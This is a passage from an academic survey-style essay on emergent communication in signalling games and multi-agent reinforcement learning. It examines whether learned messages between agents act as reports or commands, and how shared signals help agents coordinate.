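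The result depends on ignoring who received the message. Under the directive code, receiver 1 gets m₁ only in w₁, so it can infer both the state and the act from m₁. Under the assertive code, receiver 1 always answers m₁ with α₁. For either receiver on its own, this is Lewis's game again, with the same ambiguity. The codes do differ if receiver 2 gets receiver 1's message by mistake. Receiver 2 still does the right act under the assertive code, but under the directive code both receivers do the same act and the team earns nothing.

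Zollman's definitions also require perfect information on one side, which real signals rarely provide. In *Pain Signals Are Predominantly Imperative* (2016), Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein made the distinction a matter of degree. They call a signal imperative to the extent that very different states cause it but the best response stays the same, and indicative to the extent that one kind of state causes it but the best response varies. Itching is a good example of an imperative signal because its causes have little in common except that scratching helps. Pain can come from an injury, from a flame that is about to cause one, or from tired muscles, and in each case the response is to protect part of the body.

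This account of how pain feels is disputed. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, argues that the unpleasantness of pain is a command to deal with a threat to the body. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) argues that such theories can't identify a command that meets their own standards of necessity and sufficiency. The comparison between states and responses doesn't depend on either position, and it also applies to signals that nobody feels.

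We can quantify the comparison by measuring how much uncertainty remains about the state and about the act once the message is known. In the earlier example, robot A sends B the command 1 in three different situations. If the three are equally likely, a 1 leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which of them holds. If B always responds by driving through the door, no uncertainty remains about the act. If B refuses one time in ten because its load is fragile, 0.47 bits remain about the act, and the message is still mostly a command. The other figures in the table follow from the rules of each game.

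| Code | Bits left open about the state | Bits left open about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's signalling systems | 0 | 0 |
| Huttegger's two strict equilibria | 0 | 0 |
| Zollman's assertive code | 0 | 1 |
| Zollman's directive code | 1 | 0 |
| Robot A's 1, if B always obeys | 1.58 | 0 |
| Robot A's 1, if B refuses one time in ten | 1.58 | 0.47 |

The figures depend on how we describe the acts. If A's message amounts to "go to the door", B's next movement will depend on where B is standing and what is in the way. If we measured single movements, the message would leave a lot open and look like a report, even though it fully determines where B ends up.

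Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, treats this flexibility as essential. She argues that when a state in a mind or brain shapes behaviour, it represents something to be done only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours as conditions change. Otherwise it is just a trigger, like the firing of a motor neuron that makes a muscle contract. If the same standard applied to messages, few of the commands in signalling games would meet it, because the receivers have only one way to carry out each act.

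### Signals with a marker

Michael Franke, in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), argues that models should use the criteria linguists use to tell clause types apart across languages. Linguists don't identify imperatives by measuring information or checking who deliberated. Franke offers one model that separates assertions from directives by what they denote, and another by their effect in conversation. The model based on effects goes beyond the usual signalling game because norms have to evolve together with meanings.

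Chen's own game is about how languages mark the distinction. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" both concern a door being closed, but the form of the sentence shows which is the instruction. The messages discussed so far have no parts, so they can't mark the distinction this way. In Chen's game, a message has two parts, n₁ or n₂ followed by m₁ or m₂.

The state has three features, a, b and c, each with two equally likely values. The sender sees a and b, and the receiver sees c. When a has the value a₁, the right act is α₁ for b₁ and α₂ for b₂, whatever the value of c. When a has the value a₂, the right act is α₁ if b and c have the same subscript and α₂ if they don't.

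In one equilibrium, the n part of the message tracks a and the m part tracks b. After n₁m₁, the receiver does α₁ without consulting c. After n₂m₁, it knows that b₁ holds but must consult c before choosing. Chen therefore interprets n₁ as a marker for commands and n₂ as a marker for reports, with m₁ contributing the same content to both.

The players can also play this game perfectly in other ways. Each of the sender's four possible observations calls for a different response from the receiver, so the sender needs a different message for each. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the messages, and all earn the same reward. In eight of these equilibria, each part of the message tracks a single feature of the state, while in the other sixteen, at least one part has no meaning of its own. For example, m₁ might go with b₁ when a₁ holds and with b₂ when a₂ holds.

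Chen simulated the game with simple reinforcement learning. Of the runs that reached one of the 24 equilibria, about a third reached one of the eight he can interpret, as we would expect if all 24 were equally likely. The simulations therefore show that agents can learn a marked code, but not that the learning process favours such codes.

### Can every command be read as a report?

An obvious objection to Chen's interpretation is that n₁ simply means a₁. On this reading, n₁m₁ is the report "a₁ and b₁", and the game contains no commands. Chen accepts that this reading is legitimate and claims only that his own is plausible too. He adds that the objection would be less attractive in a larger game where the receiver first had to decide whether to consult c.

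The objection looks stronger when we measure how much uncertainty each message leaves. The message n₁m₁ leaves none about what the sender saw or about the act, so it is a neutral signal in Lewis's sense. The message n₂m₁ also leaves none about what the sender saw, but it leaves one bit about the act, so it is a report. By Zollman's definition, Chen's equilibria therefore contain reports and neutral signals but no commands. They couldn't contain commands, because a sender that used one message for two different observations would lose reward.

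The objection also applies, in a more general form, to messages that leave the state open. When A sends a 1, we can always say it is reporting that either the floor is clear, the crate is light, or A needs help. Whatever rule a sender follows, its message indicates that the state is one of those in which it sends that message.

The two kinds of message still differ, even though this reading is always available. The three situations have little in common except that B should drive through the door in each of them, so the shortest accurate description of what A is reporting mentions what B should do. The information is also of little use for anything else, so B can't use it to adapt its response to the facts. If B had to lower its bumper to push a crate but not to cross a clear floor, it could not work out from A's message whether to lower it, but it could from a report that the crate was there.

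Some philosophers have argued for the opposite reduction. Bertrand Russell suggested that a statement should begin with "know that", which would make it an order. Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, defends a modified version, on which whatever makes an utterance an assertion is also enough to make it a directive. Schiller starts from the view that the intention behind an utterance determines what kind of speech act it is, and takes assertion to be an attempt to change the common ground, the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. They don't have to believe this information, only to accept it, which means being ready to act as though it were true. People accept things in this sense for practical reasons. So someone who asserts something is trying to change how others are prepared to act, as is someone who gives a directive.

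The argument depends on treating acceptance, rather than belief, as the aim of assertion. Belief responds to evidence, and a belief's usefulness is not a good reason to hold it. Anyone who thinks that assertions aim at belief can therefore reject the conclusion. Schiller also doesn't deny a meaningful difference between asserting that something is so and directing someone to do something. The argument is about what speakers intend, so it doesn't carry over to networks that may have no intentions.

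### Signals that are both

Millikan instead thinks that many simple signals describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Her definitions use function in the sense given earlier, but with reproduction or copying in place of training. A signal is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if the users' normal response can do its job only when some condition holds. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call persists because it brings them to food, so it is directive. It can do this only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also descriptive. Its two contents are roughly "come here and eat" and "there is food here now".

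Millikan stresses that such a call is not a report and a command joined together. It leads directly to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food nearby, recalling that it wants to eat, and concluding that it should go. A creature that used pure reports would have to be able to combine them with goals, and one that used pure commands would have to be able to combine them with facts, so Millikan considers the hybrid signal more primitive than either.

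The receiver in Lewis's game is much like the chick, since its rule maps each message directly to an act. If Millikan is right, it is a mistake to keep looking for evidence that m₁ is really a report or really a command. A message can become more purely a report only when the receiver has something to combine it with, as Chen's receiver does when it checks c after n₂.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that this category may be too broad. Millikan's account is a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive a representation's content from its function. According to Artiga, if these theories treat simple representations as both descriptive and directive, they have to treat all representations that way, which removes much of the reason for a special category. One possible reply is that this is a problem for teleosemantics, not for the category.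 A chick that responds directly still differs from an animal that combines what it hears with what it knows and wants, whatever theory of content we adopt, and this difference in the receiver is the one that matters for learned messages.

### Why give orders when facts are free?

If sending a message carries no penalty, it may seem odd for a sender to tell someone what to do instead of sharing the facts and leaving the choice open. *Directives, expressives, and motivation* (Suzuki, 2017) presents an economic model of a related choice, faced by a supervisor who knows which of several technologies suits the current conditions. She isn't sure whether the agent who works for her also knows this, and estimates the probability that he does as p. The agent decides how hard to work and chooses either one of these technologies or a safe one, which is never the best but is always better than a wrong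 guess. The crucial assumption is that he finds effort more unpleasant when he thinks the supervisor doesn't trust his competence.

The supervisor would therefore like to appear trusting, but any supervisor could say "I trust you", whether or not she meant it. Suzuki shows that she can make the claim credible by staying vague about what to do. As an illustration, suppose the right technology produces 1 unit of output, the safe one produces 0.6, and an agent who feels trusted produces a constant 0.1 more. If the supervisor is vague, an agent who doesn't know the conditions uses the safe technology, so vagueness lowers output by (1 − p) × 0.4 on average. At p = 0.9 this loss is 0.04, which is less than she gains from his extra effort. At p = 0.2 it is 0.32, and she does better to tell him what to do. The loss equals the gain at p = 0.75. Agents can therefore infer that a vague supervisor trusts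 them and that one who gives instructions does not.

In another equilibrium, the supervisor always gives instructions, and they imply nothing about trust. Suzuki argues that this equilibrium is less stable because it is not neologism-proof whenever the equilibrium with vague, trusting supervisors exists. Roughly, an equilibrium is neologism-proof if no new message, such as "I trust you", could be credible enough to upset the existing convention.

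Suzuki defines a directive as a message that reveals the true state and leads the agent to the right act. Such a message leaves neither the supervisor nor the agent anything to decide, so it belongs with Lewis's neutral signals. The supervisor chooses between telling the agent the full state and telling him nothing about it. The model explains why instructions can cause offence, but not why anyone would give an order instead of stating a fact.

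Two everyday cases from Huttegger come closer to separating reports from commands. A doctor usually tells patients what to do rather than what is wrong with them, because most patients couldn't work out the treatment from the diagnosis. But someone making their own decision, who knows things about it that others don't, wants information from others rather than instructions.

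## Do trained agents send reports or commands?

Several experiments have trained pairs of agents in which one has information and the other has to act, so a message could be either a report or a command. Lewis's game was ambiguous because each fact went with exactly one act, and an experiment has to break that link to tell reports from commands. There are two ways to do this, though few experimenters have used either. One is to keep the fact the same and move the receiver. If robot A has located a parcel at the north end of the hall, it can send the same report wherever B is standing, but an order to turn left has to become an order to turn right once B faces the other way. The other is to change the fact while the right act stays the same, in which case a report should change but a command should not.

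### Symbols for actions, places and agents

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) trained agents that moved about a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a goal that only it knew, made up of an action (go to a place, look at it, or do nothing), a landmark, and the agent that should carry out the action. Red's goal, for example, might be for Blue to go to the green landmark. All the agents shared one reward. They saw the landmarks but not each other, and each had its own randomly rotated frame of reference, so they had no common directions to refer to. At every step an agent could send one of up to 20 symbols, for a small penalty.

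In Mordatch and Abbeel's experiments, agents developed separate symbols for the landmarks' colours, for the types of action and, in larger groups, for the agents themselves. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled these symbols GOTO, GREEN, BLUE-AGENT and so on, noting that the labels were only for readability. In tests, the average reward was −0.392 with a communication channel and −0.920 without one.

The exchanges read like commands. When a receiver got GOTO, it headed for the centre of all the landmarks until it received the colour of the one to approach. When two senders gave a receiver conflicting tasks, it performed an average of the two. Mordatch and Abbeel also removed the symbols and let the agents see one another. Senders then looked towards the right landmark or led the way there. If the receiver could perceive neither symbols nor partners, the senders pushed it to the target. Pushing isn't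 a way of reporting anything, and training evidently rewarded getting the receiver to the right place by any available means.

All of this is also consistent with reading the messages as reports. Red knows that Blue should go to the green landmark, so stating that fact and ordering Blue to go there would convey the same thing. The message leaves nothing open about the sender's goal or the task, which makes it neutral between report and command in Lewis's sense. The training also rewarded reports directly. Each agent had to predict every other agent's goal g, and the team received an extra reward of −Σ‖ĝ − g‖², which is higher when the predictions ĝ are closer to the goals. Even the averaging is inconclusive, because a receiver that treated the two messages as reports of what its partners needed might also compromise. To separate the two readings, the private goals would have to be facts that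 didn't already name an act.

Some methods of analysis settle the question in advance. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) proposes a way to translate between agents' messages and human language. It defines the meaning of a message z as the belief that z would give the listener about the speaker's state,

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b),

where x_a is the speaker's state and x_b the listener's. Two messages are good translations of each other if they lead to nearly the same belief in every context. On this definition every message counts as a report, orders included.

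### Routes through a grid

The task in *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020) comes closer to separating reports from commands, because the sender's private information is a location rather than an assignment. The sender sees where the goal is on a 5 × 5 grid, and its only action is to send one symbol. The receiver sees the symbol and its own position, and moves one cell at a time. Episodes end at random, after 3, 5 or 10 steps on average depending on the setting, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver reaches the goal before then. The sender can't see the receiver but doesn't need to, because the receiver always starts at the centre.

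Kajić and colleagues tested the trained sender and receiver separately. They placed the goal in each cell in turn and recorded the sender's symbol. Then they placed the receiver in each cell, gave it each symbol, and recorded its move. They repeated this for five wall layouts and for different numbers of symbols.

With three or four symbols, each one usually covered a region, such as a room or a quarter of the grid. The receiver often responded by sweeping the region, and in one empty grid it visited every cell of the region exactly once. With nine symbols, most covered the goals along one shortest path, which the receiver followed until it reached the goal. With still more symbols, senders tended to give each location its own. Scores rose with each added symbol until there were about enough for a set of shortest paths that covered the grid (four in one layout, eight in the others), and then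 levelled off.

The path code groups goals by what the receiver should do about them. The empty grid has 24 possible goals and needs eight paths, or three goals per path on average. If every path covers exactly three, a symbol leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits open about the goal and none about the route, the same figures as for robot A's command in the earlier table. A code with one symbol per location leaves nothing open about either. By this measure, widening the channel turned commands into neutral signals. (The calculation is not in the paper, which describes the codes without measuring what they leave open.)

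A path symbol can still be read accurately as a report that "the goal is somewhere on this line", and a report reading seems more natural for the regions, because the cells in a region share a room as well as a route. The receiver would also have appeared to follow commands under either reading, because it had no memory and saw only the symbol and its own position, so the symbol determined its move in every cell. Starting it in different places would have helped to separate the two readings. A receiver that treated a symbol as the name of a room should head for that room from anywhere, while one that treated it as a series of moves would end up in the wrong place. The probes of individual cells resemble this test, but a receiver that always starts from the centre gets little practice in cells off its usual routes, so its moves there may be weak evidence of how it interprets the symbol. Kajić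 and colleagues describe the messages both as places ("upper left room") and as directions ("Turn left and go down that way").

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021), the sender, an "oracle", has a map of a simulated house that shows the position and heading of the receiver, a "navigator". The navigator has a camera and must find a series of coloured objects. The two exchange messages at every step. With one type of channel, navigators found 70% of the objects in three-object episodes, compared with 26% without an oracle and 24% with random messages.

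Patel and colleagues interpret some of the oracle's messages as "goal is close in front of you" and "goal is behind you". Such a message could equally be a report of where the object lies relative to the navigator or an order to turn. It isn't a report of a place on the map, because it changes when the navigator turns round, even though the object hasn't moved. The oracle's software crops and rotates the map around the navigator before the oracle's network receives it, so the network works with relative positions from the start. The navigator's messages to the oracle varied with the colour of the object it was looking for, which the oracle had no other way to know. These messages are as clear a report as any in these experiments, although they also work as requests for directions.

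### A listener built to receive reports

If a message goes straight into the network that chooses the receiver's actions, the sender can use it to dictate those actions. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, warn that messages then become "merely commands". They add that training a receiver to show causal influence may make this worse, because it encourages the receiver to change its behaviour immediately after every message. They propose instead a receiver that acts on information about something out of sight as it would if it could see that thing directly.

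This receiver is built around a *world model*, a network trained to predict future observations. The world model combines the message with the receiver's current view to predict what the receiver will see later, and the network that chooses actions gets this prediction instead of the message. In the task, a path forks into two corridors, one of which contains a flag. The sender sees the whole map, while the receiver sees only one cell in each direction and has time to explore only one corridor. Without communication, the receiver succeeds about half the time.

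Because the belief predicts images, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky could decode it into a picture. After training, the picture for a given message showed part of a route with the flag in the corresponding corridor. In the smaller version of the game, the agents did about as well as agents with an ordinary receiver.

The pictures are a good guide to what a message leads a receiver to expect, but they don't rule out commands, because the model learns from what the receiver sees afterwards. Suppose a message works as "go left". The receiver goes left and, in successful episodes, finds the flag. The model then learns to predict a left corridor with a flag in it after that message, and the picture looks the same as if the message had been a report. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky accept that the distinction between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor" is not important in their task. It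 would matter, for example, if the receiver found the left corridor blocked and had to look for another way to the flag.

### What the best message leaves out

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, a September 2026 preprint, Chauhan and Bera work out what a sender should transmit when the channel carries only a limited number of bits per decision, then test whether trained agents find such a code.

Let H be everything the sender has observed and M its message. Let Ψ be a summary of how H bears on the receiver's choice. It covers what H implies about the receiver's own information, and how much each of the receiver's possible responses would be worth. U is any randomness the agents share. Their first theorem is that under the best protocol, wherever the bit limit actually costs the team something,

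I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0.

Once Ψ is known, the message reveals nothing further about what the sender saw.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best sender's messages revealed something beyond Ψ. We could replace the sender's rule with one that depends only on Ψ and draws each message at random, as often as the old rule produced it for that Ψ. The receiver would still face the same mixture of messages and situations, so the team would earn just as much. But the messages would carry less information, and since the limit is on information, the old rule can't have been the best.

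Robot A, for example, had three reasons for sending B through the door. If B should do the same thing in all three cases, the best message under a tight limit is the same for all of them. But if B has to lower its bumper when there is a crate to push, that case needs its own message, provided the limit leaves room for it.

It would be easy to read this theorem as a proof that the best messages are commands, but what it favours is relevance. When the receiver knows nothing useful that the sender doesn't, all that matters is which act is best, and a command is enough. When the right act also depends on something only the receiver knows, the message has to supply facts that the receiver can combine with its own, which is what a report does. (This application to reports and commands is an inference from the theorem.)

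Chauhan and Bera also derive that a code designed to reconstruct the sender's observation wastes capacity on distinctions the receiver doesn't need. They calculated the loss exactly for one family of small problems, separate from their robot experiments. The best code scored 1.0 and the reconstructing code 0.9064. Communication added 0.20 in total, so the loss of 0.0936 was 47% of the benefit. They stress that this percentage depends on the family's parameters and that only the direction of the effect is general.

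### Two bits in three arenas

The experiments use three tasks in a physics simulator. In each task, the first agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values, and the second agent has to act on it.

- In the *uncoupled* arena, a drone sees which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle can sense the goal only within 0.7 metres, and the two can't touch.
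- In the *partly coupled* arena, two robot arms grip a bar and must lift it to one of four targets. One arm can't see the target. Chauhan and Bera also removed the bar and the other arm's hand from its observations, since it could otherwise have followed the bar's movements.
- In the *rigidly coupled* arena, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each feels where the other is going.

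Chauhan and Bera compared a learned sender with a scripted one that sends a fixed symbol for each hidden value. Both had four symbols, or two bits per decision. The receivers learned in every condition, and each condition had 25 training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average share of episodes that succeeded.

| Arena | Unlimited channel | Scripted sender, 2 bits | Learned sender, 2 bits | No messages |
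|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partly coupled | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigidly coupled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The zero in the first row makes the channel look more valuable than it is. Without messages the vehicle learned to stand still, but a simple script that guesses a sector and drives there succeeds 24.2% of the time. In the rigid arena, messages didn't help because the agents could already feel what they needed to know through the box.

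In the partly coupled arena, the learned sender's lead over silence was 0.068, with a margin of error of 0.163, so it may have been no use at all. The scripted sender beat the learned one by 0.374. Two bits were clearly enough for the task, so the channel's width can't be why the learned sender failed.

The learned sender in the table used a variant of DIAL. RIAL did better in the partly coupled arena, reaching 0.691, which was a significant improvement on silence but still 0.245 below the scripted sender. In Foerster and colleagues' games, DIAL had done better than RIAL.

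Chauhan and Bera attribute the differences between the arenas to physical coupling. That is plausible, but the arenas also differ in their robots and tasks. The researchers could have tested the claim within one arena by restoring the second arm's view of the bar, but they say they haven't made this comparison.

These results also don't show that commands beat reports. Naming one of four values takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the limit left room for a full report of the hidden value, and the agents could send a new message every 25 milliseconds. The scripted sender, which did best, only named the value. The theorem applies where a tight limit forces the sender to leave something out, but in these arenas the sender could name the hidden value in full.

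### A sender in search of a receiver

To find out why the learned sender failed, Chauhan and Bera started some runs with agents from the scripted condition. The receiver had already learned to respond to a symbol for each target, but the sender's message output was untrained. Average success in the partly coupled arena rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Success improved in 16 of the 25 seeds, stayed the same in 7 and fell in 2.

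They conclude by elimination that reinforcement learning fails to discover the protocol, since the channel can represent a working code and agents that have the code keep it through further training. RIAL had the same problem in the two-bit game because the receiver couldn't yet interpret the messages.

The size of the rescue is harder to interpret because the new runs inherited both agents' movement skills and the receiver's response to messages, and their 15 million training steps came on top of the 15 million in the scripted runs. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge both problems. They didn't train ordinary agents for 30 million steps, so slow learners might still have found a code in that time. They report one channel that looked like a complete failure partway through training, at 0.38, but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

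### The sector or the steering?

Chauhan and Bera examined what the learned messages contained only in the uncoupled arena, where the protocol worked. They predicted from their theorem that the code would track the receiver's steering and not the fixed label of the goal's sector. In an appendix, they tested this by trying to guess various facts from the current symbol. The score, called *lift*, is the accuracy of the best guess for each symbol minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

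| What the symbol might indicate | Lift |
|---|---|
| Sector that contains the goal | 0.176 |
| Direction in which the vehicle must steer, in four ranges | 0.167 |
| Whether it must turn left or right | 0.058 |
| Distance to the goal, in four ranges | 0.021 |
| Time elapsed, in four ranges | 0.011 |
| Whether the vehicle already points the right way | 0.003 |

All but the last are statistically significant. The sector and the steering direction are about equal, so the prediction held only in part. The discussion still describes the mixture as consistent with the theorem, which seems generous because the prediction had ruled out the sector label.

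The figures rule out the simplest kind of report, in which each symbol stands for one sector, because the symbol would then identify the sector every time. In a related analysis, a decoder fitted to one pair's messages named the right sector 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always choosing the most common sector. The vehicles still reached the goal in about 98% of episodes, so the receivers must have been getting something other than a fixed label for each sector.

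The table doesn't establish that the symbol is a steering command, because it scores sector and steering direction separately even though the two are related. A vehicle that hasn't gone far must steer towards the goal's sector, so a symbol that tracks one will partly track the other. A better comparison would hold the sector fixed and check whether the symbol still changed with the steering direction, then do the reverse.

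Success averaged 0.980 when agents played with their own training partners and 0.144 across all 600 pairings of a sender with a receiver from another run, which is lower than the 0.242 for the script that ignores messages. The pairs differed in more than the symbols they used for the sectors. If that had been the only difference, a table translating one pair's four symbols into the other's would have recovered almost all of the lost success. The best table recovered about 17%, and even a deliberately shuffled one recovered 9%.

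This result also went against another of the preprint's theorems, that under certain conditions the best protocols should be translations of each other if the translation can vary with context. Letting the translations vary with context made them slightly worse. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the arena, where episodes ended so early that two of the four contexts had almost no data. The theorem may well be right, but the results from these agents don't support it.

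These results all come from one recent preprint. Its robot experiments use a single family of learning algorithms in one simulator. Its proofs were written with the help of a language model, and exact numerical checks cover only small problems.

### Conditions that favour each

A channel with few symbols favours commands, at least when the receiver has little to add. Kajić and colleagues showed that senders with few symbols grouped together goals that one route could serve, and Chauhan and Bera's theorem explains why such grouping helps. But the receivers on the grid could only follow the symbol they got. None of these studies limited the symbols available to a sender whose receiver could also have used facts, so we can only infer that the sender would give commands in that case.

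Step-by-step orders also require the sender to know the receiver's situation. A sender that can't see which way the receiver is facing doesn't know whether to tell it to turn left. In preliminary runs, Patel and colleagues hid the navigator's position from the oracle, and the agents learned neither the task nor a useful way to communicate. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of working out the navigator's position from its camera. The runs are consistent with commands needing a sender that has a good view of the receiver, but they don't show that agents switch to reports when that view is missing.

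Whether an command or a report is more useful can depend on how long the message has to remain useful. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) separates *instructions*, which name an action for the listener to take, from *descriptions*, which tell it how much some feature is worth. A listener given an instruction takes the named action if it is available and otherwise chooses at random. A description such as ⟨Blue, −2⟩ can guide any later choice that involves something blue. In simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that instructions were most useful over short horizons, and that speakers who could send descriptions sent only those when the horizon H was greater than 2. These speakers chose among messages with fixed meanings, so the result doesn't show which kind agents would invent.

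What the receiver already knows can also affect whether a signal is used. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, used a genetic algorithm, not reinforcement learning, to evolve pairs of simulated robots that could detect a feeding zone only by driving over it. Each could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell which direction it came from. In a single run where the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. Without the compass, one of three runs in a small arena produced a signal tied to the food, another produced a constant beacon, and in the third the robots didn't use the signal. All three runs had similar success. Like the call of Millikan's hen, the food signal can be described equally well as "food here" or "come here".

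Reports should have the clearest advantage over commands when the receiver knows something the sender doesn't. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained agents in this situation. Two items lie on a grid, each agent learns the score of only one of them, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. An agent doesn't know what to tell the other to do unless its own item has an extreme score. Each agent sends one of four symbols at each step, and a decoder could recover the items' scores and positions from the messages with above-chance accuracy.

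Decoding a score from a message is weak evidence that the message is a report. If an agent sent "come here" whenever its score was in the upper half of the range, a decoder guessing which of ten equal ranges the score fell in would improve from 10% to 20% accuracy. A test with both scores between 160 and 240, out of a possible 250, gives stronger evidence. Agents with the channel succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that could neither send messages nor see each other. A message that only separated high scores from low ones would have been useless in this test, so at least some of the messages probably conveyed how high a score was. To confirm this, an experimenter could repeat the same messages to an agent while changing the score of its own item. If the agent went to its partner's item only when its own was worth less, it would be treating the messages as reports.

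## Can messages help agents that have nothing to report?

The two robots that can see the whole floor have no facts to exchange, but they still have to agree on which goes through the door first, even though either order would work. Karten (2023) argues in *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams* that agents need messages that coordinate their actions as well as messages about what they observe. Game theory gives a way to calculate how much this coordination is worth.

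### Two good outcomes

The standard example is the game Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose between the opera and a boxing match. If both choose the opera, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose the boxing match, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both earn 0. Both shared choices are equilibria, since a player who switches alone earns 0.

In a third equilibrium, the players choose at random and independently. Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses the opera. Player 1 then expects 2q from the opera and 1 − q from the fight, and is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, player 1 chooses the opera with probability 2/3. They meet at the opera 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the time and at the fight 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of the time, so each earns

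2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3.

The agents fail to coordinate five times in nine, and each earns less than the payoff of 1 it would get if they always settled on the other's preferred option.

Now suppose both players see the same coin toss, and go to the opera after heads and to the fight after tails. They always meet, and each gets an average payoff of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it.

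Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the general idea, now known as *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a pair of actions (a₁, a₂) from a distribution p that the players know, and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by doing something else. For player 1, with payoff u₁, this means that

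Σ p(a₁, a₂) [ u₁(a₁, a₂) − u₁(a₁′, a₂) ] ≥ 0

for every recommended action a₁ and every alternative a₁′, where the sum runs over player 2's actions. With the coin, the sum is ½ × (2 − 0) = 1 when the device recommends the opera and ½ × (1 − 0) = ½ when it recommends the fight, so player 1 obeys both times. An ordinary equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws the two actions independently.

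A message can replace the coin. The payoffs in this game never change, so a message can't reduce uncertainty about the world. But if both players go to the opera after one symbol and to the fight after another, and the two symbols are equally common, the message carries one bit of information about what the players will do.

If only player 1 sends a message and both players follow it, player 1 does best by naming the opera every time instead of tossing a coin. The players can avoid this by each sending a random bit at the same time, then going to the opera if the bits match and to the fight if they don't. As long as one of the bits is fair, the outcome is fair, so neither player can bias it alone. In a team with a common reward, nobody has a reason to cheat, so one agent can toss the coin for everyone.

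### Training can make the choice first

Before their experiments with random payoffs, Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with fixed payoffs, including Battle of the Sexes. The agents could send each other messages, and a random draw decided who spoke first. They could therefore have coordinated fairly if the first speaker had named its preferred outcome, the second had repeated it, and both had followed the message.

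None of the agents learned to do this. In Battle of the Sexes, their speaker consistency was 0.000, and the average reward was 1.500 ± 0.316. The average is exactly what the coin would give, so it would be easy to conclude that the agents had found a way to take turns. The spread suggests otherwise. Lowe and colleagues generally averaged over ten training runs and gave twice the standard error as the margin. If five runs settled on the opera and five on the fight, an agent would earn 2 in half of them and 1 in the other half. The standard deviation would be 0.5, the standard error 0.5/√10 = 0.158, and twice that is 0.316. Agents that used a coin within each run would have averaged about 1.5 in every run, with almost no spread. (The calculation is not in the paper, which doesn't list the runs separately, but it does say that agents with partly shared interests settled on a single action.)

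The agents also left the channel unused in the other fixed games. Speaker consistency was 0.000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged at most 0.015 across sets of randomly generated payoff tables. Lowe and colleagues explain that when the payoffs never change, an agent can adapt directly to the other's actions more easily than it can learn a protocol.

This makes sense for Battle of the Sexes in particular. At the start of training each player is about equally likely to choose either action, so each learns to favour its preferred outcome. They then keep choosing different actions until one switches, and from then on neither can gain by changing alone. The pair earns 3 in total, the most the game allows. A coin flip would make the split fairer but wouldn't increase the total, and the player who earns 1 can't use one without the other's cooperation.

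The same paper suggests that such agents wouldn't use a coin flip supplied by someone else, since random messages were almost unrelated to the agents' actions in the games with random payoffs.

### When a fixed habit is not enough

A coin is more useful when the agents must be unpredictable. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team earns K if both members match the opponent, and nothing otherwise.

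A fixed convention such as "always left" fails because the opponent can always go right. Randomising independently is better, but if each teammate chooses left half the time, both match the opponent only one time in four, for an average of K/4. A shared signal that the opponent can't see lets them go left together half the time and right together the other half, which raises the average to K/2 even though the signal contains no information about the opponent.

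Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds generally. If all the agents see the state and a shared random signal, they can reproduce any joint behaviour that a central controller could produce. Suppose the controller would choose one pair of actions 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. The agents divide the possible signals into two sets with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, assign one pair to each set, and take their own actions from the pair whose set contains the signal. They can divide the signals differently in each state, so the signal need not depend on the state. However, the theorem assumes that every agent already has the relevant facts, and a random signal can't supply any that are missing.

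Agents may still treat such a signal as noise. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added a training term that rewards mutual information between the signal and the agents' joint action. They tested the method in a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two agents. Each agent chooses "access" or "yield", and the pair of choices determines whether the team plays rock, paper, scissors or "well", which is never worth playing. A team does best by playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Teammates who choose independently can't do this. Paper requires one of them to choose "access" and scissors requires the other to, so if they play both moves, they will sometimes both choose "access", which produces "well".

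Before training, the four moves were about equally common across 5,000 sampled signals. After training, the agents had divided the signals into three regions, each covering about a third of the probability, and almost never played "well".

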